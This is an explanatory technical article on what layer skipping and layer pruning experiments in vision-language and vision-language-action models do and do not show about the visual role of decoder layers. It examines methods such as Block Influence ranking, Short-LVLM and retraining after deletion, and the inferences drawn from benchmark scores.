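# What layer skipping and layer pruning show, and do not show, about the visual role of layers in vision-language models

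## How a layer is removed from a vision-language model, and what is inferred from it

A vision-language model is a language model that receives an image alongside text and answers in text. LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL are well-known open families. Much of the computation in such a model happens in a stack of about thirty decoder layers, which have the same structure but different weights. Since 2024, researchers trying to reduce compute have removed a quarter of these layers, or up to half with retraining, with little loss on common benchmarks. Whether these results show that the removed layers did nothing with the image depends on exactly what the researchers removed and how the rest of the model works without it.

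### From image to answer

The decoder receives an image as vectors rather than pixels. A vision encoder, usually pretrained separately on pictures and captions, divides the image into square patches and produces one vector for each. An image of 336 by 336 pixels with patches 14 pixels wide gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this figure for LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that appears throughout this literature. A small network called the projector then converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the same size and format as the language model's word vectors. The model combines the image tokens with the vectors for the words of the prompt, and the decoder processes them as a single sequence.

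Each decoder layer has two parts. Self-attention lets every position in the sequence collect information from the positions before it, which makes it the only part of the decoder where something about the image can pass from an image token to a word. The feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it works on; each adds something to it. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, write this for a whole layer as

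x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

where x(l) stands for the vectors that enter layer l, and f for everything the layer computes from them with its own weights. Over L layers the final state is therefore x(0) + f(x(0)) + f(x(1)) + … + f(x(L−1)), the original input plus one contribution per layer. This running sum is the residual stream.

Removing a layer is practical because each layer adds its output to its input. If layer l is removed, its term f(x(l)) drops out of the sum and x(l) passes unchanged to the next layer, which can process it because it has the usual size and may have much of the usual content. But the next layer now computes its contribution from x(l) instead of x(l+1), so that contribution changes, and so does every later one. Gromov and colleagues stress that the terms of the sum are therefore not independent, and that the mismatch should in general be very damaging. They expect the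 mismatch to stay small only where the stream changes slowly from layer to layer. They also expect deleting an early layer to do more harm than deleting a late one, since more layers follow it.

A vision-language model produces an answer in two phases. In prefill, it passes the entire prompt, including the image tokens, through all the layers at once, and each layer stores vectors (keys and values) that later positions can use through attention. In generation, it produces the answer token by token, and each new token passes through the layers and attends to the stored vectors. The first answer token comes from prefill, at the last position of the prompt, so a one-word answer hardly needs the second phase. Fan and colleagues removed the stored image vectors from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B for the generation phase only. The score fell from 62.0 to 61.7 on GQA, a test of questions about scenes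 with mostly one-word answers, and from 31.2 to 26.1 on MM-Vet, which asks for longer answers.

### Ways of taking a layer out

Four interventions recur, and results from one do not carry over to another without argument.

| Intervention | Path of the tokens at layer l | What layer l still computes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | All tokens go straight to the next layer; the weights leave the model | Nothing |
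| Skipping for all tokens | The same path; the weights stay in the model | Nothing |
| Skipping for some tokens | The chosen tokens pass by unchanged; the others go through | Its usual update for the other tokens |
| Bypassing attention only | All tokens go through the feed-forward network alone | An update for each position, with no exchange between positions |

Without retraining, deleting a layer gives the same answers as skipping it for all tokens. In practice, deletion also saves memory and is often followed by retraining. Deletion experiments typically exempt some parts of the model from the start. For example, *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* (2026) keeps the encoder, the projector, and the first and last decoder layers, and deletes 10, 25 or 40 per cent of the layers in between.

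When only some tokens skip a layer, what the result shows depends on which tokens they are. *Skipping Computations in Multimodal LLMs* (Shukor and Cord, 2024) compares skipping for the whole sequence with skipping only for the words the model generates. In the second case, the image has already passed through every layer during prefill, so a small drop in performance is little evidence of whether the skipped layers were needed to read the image. Other experiments skip layers only for the image tokens. *Skip-It?* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) sorts these methods into late entry, where the image tokens join the text after some number of layers, and early exit, where they leave the sequence before the last layer. Text tokens pass through every layer in both.

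Early exit also does more than stop visual processing, because text tokens can no longer attend to the image tokens once they are discarded. When Fan and colleagues discarded all image tokens from layer 20 onward in LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on GQA fell from 61.95 to 59.13. When they skipped visual processing at layer 20 alone and kept the image tokens, it fell only to 61.66. Visual processing at layer 20 could therefore be skipped with little loss, even though later layers still used the image.

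The effect also depends on which part of a layer is removed. In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024) switched off components in the last third of the layers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, a text-only model. The average score over four benchmarks was 58.5 for the intact model, 56.8 without attention in those layers, 48.2 without their feed-forward networks, and 45.4 without the layers altogether. At least in that model, then, a result from bypassing attention is weak evidence about whole layers.

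Masking, also known as attention knockout, is similar to these methods and easily confused with them. The layer still runs for every token, but the experimenter prevents text positions from attending to image positions. This tests the attention path from image to text positions rather than the layer as a whole. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) compares the two approaches on the same models, using layer skipping for image tokens in one series of experiments and knockout in the other. Each is applied either cumulatively from the input or in a sliding window of five layers.

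### The text-only origin, and the score that ranks layers

Layer removal began with text models. According to Tyukin and colleagues, researchers had dropped layers from BERT-like models by 2022 or 2023. The method became popular for large language models in March 2024, when two preprints appeared.

One was by Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*. They ranked layers with a score called Block Influence:

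BI(l) = 1 − average of cos(x(l), x(l+1))

The cosine is 1 when the vector leaving the layer points in the same direction as the vector that entered it, and it is averaged over texts and token positions. If the incoming vector has length 10 and the layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the cosine is 10/√101, or about 0.995, and the layer's score is about 0.005. Men and colleagues computed these scores on unlabelled text and deleted the lowest-scoring layers without any retraining. They removed 10 of the 40 layers in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 55.0 to 52.2 according to their introduction, or to 54.69 according to their results table, a small loss either way. When they removed about 27 per cent of the parameters from the 7-billion-parameter version, its MMLU score fell only from 45.39 to 43.96, but its score on XSum,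 a summarisation test, fell from 19.40 to 0.67.

In a paper whose final version appeared in 2025, Gromov and colleagues looked for blocks of consecutive layers whose input and output were separated by a small angle. They deleted the block with the smallest angle, then repaired the damage with a short round of fine-tuning, which they call healing. Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat until they had removed roughly half the layers of the Llama 2 models, then fell abruptly to chance. For the Qwen models of the time, it fell when about 20 per cent of the layers had been removed. They also asked whether the deeper layers are useless. Their evidence is against this, because performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, dropped with any amount of pruning.

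Researchers have also applied this ranking to vision-language models. *Short-LVLM* (Ma, Suo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same sum and the same cosine, and *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) uses Block Influence by name. Men and colleagues found that removing layers with higher scores did more damage, which gives the score some empirical support. However, the score measures how much a layer changes the hidden state, which is only loosely related to how much the model uses that change.

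The averaging matters more when the prompt includes an image. In a prompt of 576 image tokens and 24 text tokens, a layer might leave 599 of the 600 vectors unchanged but rotate the last one by 60 degrees. Its Block Influence would be 0.5/600, or about 0.0008, which is about one-sixth that of the layer in the example above if that layer rotated every token equally. Yet the model predicts the first word of the answer from the last position. Gromov and colleagues avoid this dilution by measuring the angle only at the final token, but their score does not measure what the layer does to the image tokens themselves.

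Hartman and colleagues formally distinguish how much a layer changes its input from how much it matters to a task. A layer is geometrically redundant if the expected cosine distance between its input and output is small. It is functionally redundant for a task Z if the best possible prediction of Z from its output is close, in expected squared difference, to the best possible prediction from its input. They prove that a cosine distance below ε/2 keeps this squared difference below 2(α² + β²)ε, where α and β limit how fast the best prediction of Z can change as the vectors change. If α and β are large, a tiny change in the vectors can still change an answer. Functional redundancy is also defined for a specific task, so a layer may be redundant for one task and not for another. The theorem applies to ideal predictors, whereas a pruned model has to use its existing later layers.

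### What people conclude from a small loss

Most pruning papers draw conclusions only about compression. Shukor and Cord hypothesise that language models are "highly overparametrized for general multimodal tasks", which does not attribute a function to any particular layer. Ma and colleagues aim to make models smaller and faster. Gromov and colleagues go a little further, but conclude only that if removing a layer leaves accuracy intact on a set of questions, its weights are "not necessary for storing the knowledge needed to answer those questions".

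Other papers do assign functions to layers at particular depths. Fan and colleagues describe the deep layers of their models as "focusing solely on linguistic refinement". They based this on two observations, without deleting any deep layers. Discarding the image tokens from layer 26 onward moved accuracy on GQA only from 61.95 to 61.91, and they inspected which words the intermediate states favoured for a picture of a shop sign. The GQA result is decent evidence that this model can finish the benchmark's questions without using the image after layer 26, but showing that the later layers "solely" refine language would take more evidence. In *PlaM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) masked image tokens from a given layer upward in five models and found that scores level off when the mask begins late enough. They called the last stage one of degradation and absorption, but present their account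 only as a plausible explanation. *Look Less, Reason More* (2026) instead describes deep layers in which attention among image tokens becomes redundant while the feed-forward networks remain essential for keeping the image tokens aligned with the language model. These accounts may concern somewhat different depths, but they do not obviously assign the same functions to the deep layers.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that general performance holds up or improves slightly when image tokens skip the first six layers, and concludes from this that early layers contribute little to refining those tokens. The full argument, in its strongest form, is as follows.

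1. Without layer l, the model scores almost as well on benchmark B as it does intact. (A measurement.)
2. So layer l is dispensable on B. (This restates the measurement.)
3. The score on B would fall if the answers lost visual support. (Needs support.)
4. Any visual work that layer l does in the intact model goes undone once the layer is out. (Needs support.)
5. So layer l has no visual role on the tasks in B. (Follows from 1, 3 and 4.)
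6. The tasks in B stand for visual tasks in general. (Needs support.)
7. So layer l has no visual role. (Follows from 5 and 6.)

A layer is dispensable if the reduced model can still reach a certain score on a certain test. It has no visual role if, in the intact model, it does not read, change or carry image information in a way that affects the answer. A dispensable layer can still have a visual role, for instance when the test is too coarse to detect the effect of removing it, or when the remaining layers compensate for its removal. If the model is not retrained, a small drop in score on B does put a limit on how much layer l alone can contribute to that score, which may be all an engineer needs to know.

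Experiments on text-only models suggest that a layer can be easy to remove and still contribute to the output. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports an experiment that skips one layer and measures the effect on all later ones. Nearly all layers mattered for the token the model was about to produce, but layers in the second half depended very little on each other. Layers like these would be easy to remove one at a time, because removing one barely disturbs the rest. Redundancy may also depend at least partly on how it is measured. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found in 2026 that the layers which look redundant in Llama and Qwen models can change substantially with the calibration objective, the quantity an experimenter uses to pick them.

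Inferring a visual role from a large loss is also unreliable. Fan and colleagues blocked all attention from text to image in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and accuracy on GQA fell from 61.95 to 57.41. They then let the text attend to a single randomly chosen image token and gave it all the attention weight that had gone to the other 575. Accuracy returned to 61.98. The initial drop therefore does not show that these layers read the image. They lacked a place for the attention weight to go, and almost any image token could serve as one.

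## Skipping half the blocks: the 2024 study by Shukor and Cord

At a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, Shukor and Cord presented experiments in which they skipped half the layers of a language model that answered questions about images. The intact model scored 63.49 on VQAv2, a large set of such questions. With half the layers skipped, it scored 61.56, 0.13 or 59.13, depending on which tokens skipped the layers and on whether Shukor and Cord retrained part of the model. The score of 61.56 is not evidence that half the layers do no visual work.

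### The model and the skipping rule

The main model joins a frozen image encoder to a frozen OPT-6.7B, a text-only language model with 6.7 billion parameters. Only the mapping module between them is trained. This module serves as the projector and is a five-layer transformer with about 7 million parameters. It uses about ten learned query vectors to collect information from the encoder's output and pass it to the language model. The language model therefore receives about ten vectors per image, compared with 576 in LLaVA-1.5. Shukor and Cord trained a separate mapping module for each task, including video and audio tasks. Because OPT was trained only on text and stayed frozen, its layers process images with weights that were never trained on images.

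The study uses a starting layer and an interval to choose which layers to skip. An interval of two skips every second layer from the starting layer onward, and a longer interval skips fewer. The rule ignores the input and any measure of a layer's importance, such as Block Influence. It also spreads the skipped layers through the depth of the model, so the results measure the effect of skipping a fraction of the layers and reveal little about any particular layer.

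With skipping from layer 4 onward, the model kept over 90 per cent of its original question-answering score with up to 33 per cent of the layers skipped. On captioning, only 15 to 25 per cent could be skipped, depending on the dataset. In both cases, only generated tokens skipped layers. When the image and question tokens skipped them too, the model kept 90 per cent of its question-answering score with up to 25 per cent of the layers skipped. Starting later helped, and layer 8 was the best starting point Shukor and Cord tried, especially at half depth. Early layers mattered more when the image tokens also skipped layers.

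Skipping whole layers did the least harm and skipping attention alone did the most. Tyukin and colleagues had found nearly the reverse in Llama 2, where skipping attention did the least harm and skipping whole layers did the most. The results do not contradict each other outright, because Shukor and Cord skipped layers at intervals and only for generated tokens, while Tyukin and colleagues skipped layers in the last third of the model for all tokens. Shukor and Cord's formula for skipping attention also normalises the vector twice before the feed-forward network, where an ordinary layer does so once, and this may cause some of the damage.

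The authors then tried the method on LLaVA-1.5, which handles many tasks with one set of weights. Skipping for generated tokens again worked best and could keep more than 90 per cent of the original performance, but the losses were generally larger than in the single-task models. They call these results preliminary. (In a separate test they removed half of LLaVA's individual weights, and its score on POPE, a test of object hallucination, went up slightly.)

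### Half depth, row by row

Shukor and Cord's results at half depth, on VQAv2 and on captions of photographs from the COCO dataset, are more revealing. On VQAv2, the model writes its answer freely and gets credit only for an exact match. The caption score, CIDEr, measures overlap with captions that people wrote for the same image. It lists the sequences of one to four words in each caption and gives more weight to those that are rarer across the dataset, so "surfboard" counts for more than "a man". The score is the cosine between the weighted lists, averaged over the human captions and the four sequence lengths. The usual implementation multiplies this average by a constant, so scores can exceed 100.

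| Condition | VQAv2 | Retention | COCO CIDEr | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 63.49 | 100% | 132.83 | 100% |
| Half the layers skipped for generated tokens only | 61.56 | 97.0% | 66.26 | 49.9% |
| Half the layers skipped for all tokens | 0.13 | 0.2% | 20.21 | 15.2% |
| Half skipped for all tokens, mapping module retrained | 59.13 | 93.1% | 131.53 | 99.0% |

When only generated tokens skip layers, the image and question still pass through every layer during prefill, so their stored keys and values are the same as in the intact model. An answer like "red" or "two" is only about one token long, and the model may have done most of its image processing before producing it. Every skipped layer could therefore have a visual role even though the model scores 61.56.

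How far the answer is settled before skipping starts depends on whether the last position of the prompt, which produces the first answer token, also skips layers. Shukor and Cord do not say, but they define the prompt as the image tokens, the start-of-sequence token and the question, so this position presumably counts as part of the prompt and goes through all the layers. If so, the intact model chooses the first token of every answer, and skipping can harm only what comes after, including the decision to stop. If not, the result is a little more informative, because the last position would have produced the first token with half the layers, though the image tokens and the rest of the question would still have gone through all of them.

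Captions are longer, and the half-depth model generates everything after the first token or so. CIDEr falls by half. The skipped layers clearly contribute something during generation, but this could be detail from the image or just the ability to continue an English sentence, since losing either would lower CIDEr.

The score of 0.13 is equally hard to interpret as a measure of vision. Many VQAv2 questions are yes-or-no questions, so a model that ignored the image and always answered "yes" would do far better. Skipping half the layers for all tokens must have broken the model's ability to produce usable answers, whatever its effect on the model's use of the image. Scores on the other tasks also collapsed, with accuracy on questions about video falling from 38.83 to 0.09 and CIDEr on audio captions from 68.24 to 2.00.

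The study's best evidence for redundancy is the less dramatic result from skipping 25 per cent of the layers. With those layers skipped for every token and no retraining, the model keeps 90 per cent of its question-answering score. It can evidently do most of this task without them, using its existing weights and image vectors.

### What retraining changes

To fix the collapse, Shukor and Cord trained a new mapping module from scratch while skipping half of OPT's layers for all tokens. They kept the other training settings the same. The VQAv2 score rose from 0.13 to 59.13, and the COCO captioning score rose from 20.21 to 131.53. The average score across five image, video and audio tasks rose from 6.28 to 71.31, compared with 72.32 for the intact model.

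OPT stayed frozen during this training, so its remaining layers have the same weights they had when the score was 0.13. Only the few vectors that represent the image changed. The remaining layers could therefore do the task once they received suitable input, and the collapse did not mean that they lacked the capacity for it.

But the retrained system differs from the original model in more than its missing layers. It also has different image vectors, which a five-layer module learned to produce for a shallower decoder. That module may have taken over some of the work that the skipped layers did in the original, and the scores would look the same either way. The experiment tests whether a given model can do without certain layers before retraining, but whether a network of that depth can learn the task afterwards. A network may well learn the task at half depth even if every layer of the full-depth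 model was handling image information.

Shukor and Cord also trained a mapping module for OPT-2.7B, a smaller model from the same family as OPT-6.7B. It scored 64.18 on VQAv2 and 132.83 on COCO, as good as OPT-6.7B or slightly better. This is useful for choosing a model, but it is not good evidence that 4 billion of the larger model's parameters are unused when it describes a photograph, because the two systems learned separately. The same limit applies to the half-depth result after retraining, which also compares separately trained systems.

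*Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* covers more recent models and separates the damage from the repair. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, deleting layers that held 30 per cent of the language model's parameters left 69.18 per cent of the original average over nine benchmarks. After recovery training this rose to 96.38 per cent. The average conceals some variation. GQA went from 61.98 down to 42.77 and back to 60.34, while MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures, went from 26.7 to 13.5 and back only to 23.4. (The recovered scores for a second model, Mini-InternVL, are harder to rely on. At the same pruning ratio they all stand at about 96.0 per cent of the intact score, on nine quite different benchmarks, which is more uniform than one would expect of separate measurements.)

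Part of this recovery comes from information supplied by the deleted layers. The training combines ordinary fine-tuning with distillation, in which the pruned model learns to match the hidden states of the intact model. Those hidden states include what the deleted layers added, so the pruned model is learning, in part, to do the deleted layers' work with its remaining layers. Distillation is therefore a sensible way to repair a pruned model, but the recovery it produces is poor evidence about whether the deleted layers were doing anything.

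After mild pruning, training only the projector was nearly enough. At a ratio of 15 per cent, it brought all three models in the study above 95 per cent of their original performance. As with OPT, much of the immediate damage lies in the poor fit between the image vectors and the layers that receive them. The study reaches a similar conclusion by comparing inputs, although in that test the layers were thinned rather than deleted. At a ratio of 15 per cent, LLaVA's average fell from 53.70 to 48.80 with the images, but only from 40.30 to 38.87 with the text of the questions alone.

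### Whether the task needs less depth

An advocate of the redundancy reading can fairly reply that a short round of training on a small dataset is unlikely to teach a model visual abilities from scratch. *Structural Pruning* reports that, for models thinned at ratios up to 45 per cent, 5 per cent of the original training data recovers most of what the full set would. If so, most of the ability must have survived in the parts that remained. And if a shallower model matches the original model's score, the task, at least as the benchmark poses it, does not require the original depth.

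This reply is right about the task, but it leaves open what the extra layers did when they were present. They may have been idle, or they may have shared work that fewer layers could do alone. *Structural Pruning* describes recovery at low pruning ratios as realignment and at high ratios as re-learning, in which the model finds "new internal pathways". This description is plausible, but the authors base it on the amount of data needed for recovery and did not look for the pathways inside the models.

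The best support for the reply comes from work on robot control. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements, and many contain the same kind of decoder as a vision-language model. In *Drop-Then-Recovery*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) deleted layers from several of these models before fine-tuning them on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 95.0 per cent of trials when fine-tuned with all 32 decoder layers, 98.3 per cent with half of them and 95.1 per cent with only two.

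Fine-tuning on such tasks does not make up for every removal. When Sun and colleagues removed half the layers of the vision encoder instead, success after the same fine-tuning was only 83.9 per cent. Recovery therefore depends partly on which layers are removed, and the recovery after removing decoder layers supports the view that these tasks need very little decoder depth. Sun and colleagues describe the language backbone as redundant, but image tokens pass through those layers as well, so the result also bears on visual processing in the decoder.

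*Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) reports similar results for other robot models. Its authors chose which layers to delete by measuring how similar the outputs of neighbouring layers were, again before fine-tuning. The pruned π0 averaged 93.9 per cent success on LIBERO, and the full model averaged 94.6 per cent. The paper's table lists six of the 18 layers as deleted but gives the number pruned as 12, which is apparently the number kept. With a tenth of the training data, the pruned model did better than the full one, at 84.6 per cent against 77.7 per cent. The authors attribute this to a smaller model overfitting less.

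In all of these comparisons, the layers were removed before the models learned the test tasks. Comparing a deep model with a shallow one that learned the same task separately gives good evidence of how much depth the task needs, but it cannot show what the deleted layers would have come to do if they had been kept during fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues also removed layers from an OpenVLA-OFT that they had already fine-tuned, without retraining it. Its success rate on one LIBERO suite fell from 98 per cent to 78 per cent with four layers removed and to 18 per cent with eight, whereas a model that lost 16 layers before fine-tuning reached 100 per cent. The two tests may not have removed the same layers, but the contrast suggests that a full-depth model can depend on its layers for a task that a much shallower model can learn.

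Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPruner*, likewise removed layers from models that could already do the tasks, but measured success both before and after retraining. On the LIBERO suite that tests spatial instructions, they deleted two different sets of eight layers from OpenVLA-OFT:

| Layers deleted | Success before retraining | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The eight whose individual removal changed the robot's actions least | 85.8% | 91.6% |
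| Layers 4 to 11 | 13.8% | 92.8% |

The authors call this a reversal, but the confidence intervals of the final figures overlap, so the figures don't establish one. Even a tie is striking, because one deletion looks nearly harmless and the other disastrous before retraining, and the difference almost vanishes after 10,000 steps of the same training. The results in the right-hand column alone don't show that the model had been relying on layers 4 to 11. Sun and colleagues draw the same distinction between a layer's importance, which is the immediate loss when it is removed, and its recoverability, which is the performance after fine-tuning.

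The recovered models also work differently inside. Lin and colleagues report that OpenVLA-OFT regained its success rate while its internal features stayed substantially different from the original's. In another model, StarVLA, the features moved closer to the original's, but under training that explicitly rewarded matching the original's hidden states. *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* gives a somewhat different account, in which the remaining layers "reorganize their feature pathways" and restore a geometry close to the original. Its evidence is a plot of the hidden states' main directions of variation, which can look alike in two networks that compute different things. On either account, the remaining layers, or the new parts around them, have changed what they do, so the recovered model is a poor guide to what each layer did in the original.

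How many layers a task appears to need depends on the training and the test. Lin and colleagues deleted 16 of OpenVLA-OFT's 32 layers. Its success rate on the object suite was 85.5 per cent when they trained only a small adapter at the gap, and 98.0 per cent when they also trained the parts that output actions and read the robot's joint positions. On that suite, they could go down to four layers and stay above 90 per cent. The configurations they report for the other three suites keep 24 layers.

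Sun and colleagues also tested pruned versions of π0.5, which has 18 decoder layers, under changed conditions. Their pruning does not remove a layer completely, because it keeps the small part that supplies keys and values to the action network. On standard LIBERO, the model with 16 layers deleted succeeded in 92.2 per cent of trials, against 91.7 per cent for the full model. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as the camera position, the lighting and the arm's starting pose, the full model averaged 81.4 per cent and the pruned one 68.8. Pruning lowered success from 85.4 to 72.7 per cent with a moved camera, and from 87.0 to 72.0 per cent with image noise. The largest drop, from 60.3 to 36.1 per cent, came with changes to the arm's starting pose, so the loss is not purely visual. Still, the pruned model, which had matched the full model on the standard test, was clearly worse at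 coping with an altered view.

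## Deleting layers without retraining: Short-LVLM and compensation in the residual stream

When researchers delete layers without retraining, the pruned model answers with the weights and image vectors it already had, so the remaining layers can't have learned new roles afterwards. They can still compensate for a missing layer within a single pass through the model, though, and a benchmark score reveals little about whether they did. Ma and colleagues ran a series of such deletions on vision-language models, and studies of text-only models show several ways a model can still give the same answer after losing layers.

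### Which layers to delete

Ma and colleagues first applied the cosine ranking from text models to LLaVA-1.5-7B. They compared each layer's input and output on the text tokens alone, on the image tokens alone, or on all tokens, and deleted the layers that changed their input least. They scored the pruned models on four image benchmarks, including POPE and MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test. When they ranked layers on only one kind of token, deleting 20 per cent of them lowered performance by about 30 per cent, which was worse than deleting layers at random. Ranking on all tokens was only slightly better. A search through combinations of layers found much better sets to delete, which shows that the model had layers to spare and that the cosine ranking was a poor way to choose them.

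The cosine ranking did better in a later experiment in the same paper. At 20 per cent deletion, the all-token version scored 75.5, down from 77.9, on A-OKVQA, a test that combines images with general knowledge, and 61.4, down from 64.3, on MMBench. It kept about 96 per cent of the original performance. Ma and colleagues do not explain the difference, but depth is a likely reason. In their main experiments, they deleted layers only from the deeper half of the model. If the first experiment allowed deletions anywhere, losing early layers may have caused much of the damage.

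Ma and colleagues also deleted the same random layers from vision-language models and from their text-only counterparts, and averaged the results over ten draws. With 20 per cent of layers deleted, Qwen-VL-Chat kept 65.8 per cent of its performance and the text-only Qwen kept 85.1 per cent. LLaVA-1.5 and its counterpart Vicuna-1.5 showed a similar pattern. This suggests that a decoder can lose fewer layers when it works on images. However, the vision-language models were scored on image benchmarks and the text-only models on language benchmarks, and retention depends partly on the score a model can get by guessing. A model that gets 86 per cent on a balanced yes-or-no test when intact would retain 58 per cent of that score by guessing, while one that gets 65 per cent on a four-option test would retain 38 per cent. Some of the 19-point gap between the Qwen models may therefore come from the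 difference in benchmarks.

The hidden states also differed more from layer to layer in LLaVA-1.5-7B than in Vicuna-1.5-7B. Ma and colleagues attribute LLaVA's greater sensitivity to this difference. Their explanation is plausible, because removing a layer would then give later layers a less familiar input, but they did not test it separately.

### Repair without training

Short-LVLM, the method that Ma and colleagues built on these results, changes both the choice of layers and what happens after deletion. To choose layers, it works as follows:

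1. Run 1,000 samples from LLaVA's training data through the intact model.
2. At each layer, compute two averages for every image token: its attention scores with the other image tokens, and its attention scores with the words of the question. The mean of the two is the token's importance score. Text tokens get scores in the same way.
3. Keep roughly the top 10 per cent of tokens and compute the cosine between the layer's input and output on those alone.
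4. Delete the layers with the highest cosine until the quota is full.

Step 2 uses attention weight as a sign that a token matters. This is only partly reliable, because some tokens receive high attention weight without supplying useful content, as the experiment with a single random image token in LLaVA-1.5 showed.

The second part, subspace-compensated pruning, alters the layers that stay. Each deleted layer p gets a partner r, the nearest surviving layer that has no partner yet. The method collects the hidden states of the calibration samples at both layers and subtracts one set from the other:

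H = X(p) − X(r)

A singular value decomposition of H then finds the 64 directions in which the two sets differ most. With these directions as the columns of a matrix V, the partner's weights W become

W′ = (I + VVᵀ) W

In effect, layer r now receives its input with the part along those 64 directions doubled and the rest unchanged. Ma and colleagues say that this reconstructs the features of the deleted layer. That is a generous description, because the formula uses the directions of the difference but not its size, and layer r still processes the result with its own weights. Even so, the scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B improve:

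| Layers deleted | Method | A-OKVQA | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Intact model | 77.9 | 64.3 |
| 20% | Cosine on all tokens | 75.5 | 61.4 |
| 20% | Cosine on important tokens | 76.1 | 62.5 |
| 20% | Cosine on all tokens, with compensation | 77.0 | 63.2 |
| 20% | Important tokens and compensation | 77.8 | 64.3 |
| 30% | Cosine on all tokens | 74.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% | Cosine on important tokens | 76.4 | 62.9 |
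| 30% | Cosine on all tokens, with compensation | 75.8 | 62.0 |
| 30% | Important tokens and compensation | 77.6 | 64.2 |

With 30 per cent of layers removed, the full Short-LVLM method kept 97.6 per cent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score over six benchmarks and 95.0 per cent of Qwen-VL-Chat's. With 40 per cent removed, LLaVA-1.5-13B kept 96.4 per cent. The losses were uneven across benchmarks. At these ratios, Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA-1.5-13B each lost about 13 per cent on MME, a test of perception and reasoning.

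The rows without compensation are more informative about visual roles, because nothing has replaced the deleted layers. In those rows the model still keeps 93 to 98 per cent of each score, which is good evidence that many layers in the deeper half are dispensable on these two tests. The compensated model has received information from the deleted layers' hidden states, as in distillation, so its scores overstate how well the original model performs without those layers.

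### Where the argument assumes independence

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little damage. The residual stream is a sum of layer contributions, and they argue that if these contributions are numerous and independent, removing a few should have a negligible effect. They credit this argument to Gromov and colleagues, who stressed that the contributions are not independent.

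Writing out the effect of a deletion shows where the assumption enters. Let x(L) stand for the final state of the intact model, and x′ for the hidden states of the model without layer l. The final state of the reduced model is

x′(L) = x(L) − f(x(l)) + Σ [f(x′(j)) − f(x(j))], summed over all layers j after l

The term f(x(l)) is the deleted layer's own contribution, and the sum is the change in the later layers' contributions caused by their changed input. If the layers are independent, the sum is zero. The term f(x(l)) is then supposed to be unimportant because it is only one of about thirty. However, the layers may not be independent, and a single layer's contribution can still be important.

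Recent measurements on text-only models suggest that the sum is often far from zero. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the contributions of neighbouring layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, a layer's contribution pointed partly against that of the layer just before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. GPT-2 and Phi models did not show the pattern, and OLMo 7B developed it during pretraining.

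A negative cosine could have a common cause, so Patrawala and colleagues also scaled one layer's contribution up or down and recorded how the next layer's contribution changed. The opposition grew almost in proportion when they scaled the contribution up and shrank when they scaled it down. When they removed the contribution entirely, the cosine turned positive, most strongly in early layers, which means that the next layer added something in the direction of what was missing. They caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this last effect may have a separate cause.

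If part of a layer's contribution normally disappears one layer later, deleting that layer removes less than the size of its contribution suggests. The pattern may carry over to vision-language models, since many of them use decoders from these same families. It may not hold for image tokens, though. Patrawala and colleagues cite earlier work that found positive similarity between layers' contributions in vision transformers.

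### Small changes that decide an answer

The argument also assumes that a small contribution is unimportant. The model's choice between two answers in effect depends on how far the final state points along one direction, and the cosine between a layer's input and output does not measure the layer's contribution along that direction.

Suppose the state entering a layer has length 100, and the wrong answer leads by 1 along the direction that decides between the right and wrong answers. The layer adds a vector of length 3 toward the right answer, which then leads by 2. The cosine between the layer's input and output is about 0.9996, which gives a Block Influence of about 0.0004. Another layer adds a vector of length 30 at right angles to both the state and the deciding direction. Its Block Influence is about 0.04, roughly a hundred times higher, but it has no direct effect on the choice. A ranking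 by cosine would delete the first layer and keep the second.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove an extreme version of this. For any labelled dataset of distinct inputs and any score above zero, they construct a transformer whose lowest-scoring layer has exactly that score. The transformer answers every item correctly, but removing that layer makes every answer wrong. This happens because later layers amplify a tiny change, while other layers make large changes in dimensions that don't affect the answer.

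A constructed model shows only that this is possible, so Hinostroza and colleagues also deleted layers one at a time from three text-only models and tested each on ten tasks. Layer 16 of OLMo had a low cosine score, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 66 per cent on average. Over the 28 middle layers, the correlation between a layer's score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. As expected, removing layers with higher scores tended to do more damage, but the relationship is weak. They also report that the cosine misjudged a layer's rank in 93.8 per cent of cases. That figure sounds worse than it is, because it counts any deviation from the exact rank, and random ranks would be wrong about 96 per cent of the time. The share of errors they class as substantial, 53.6 per cent, is a fairer summary.

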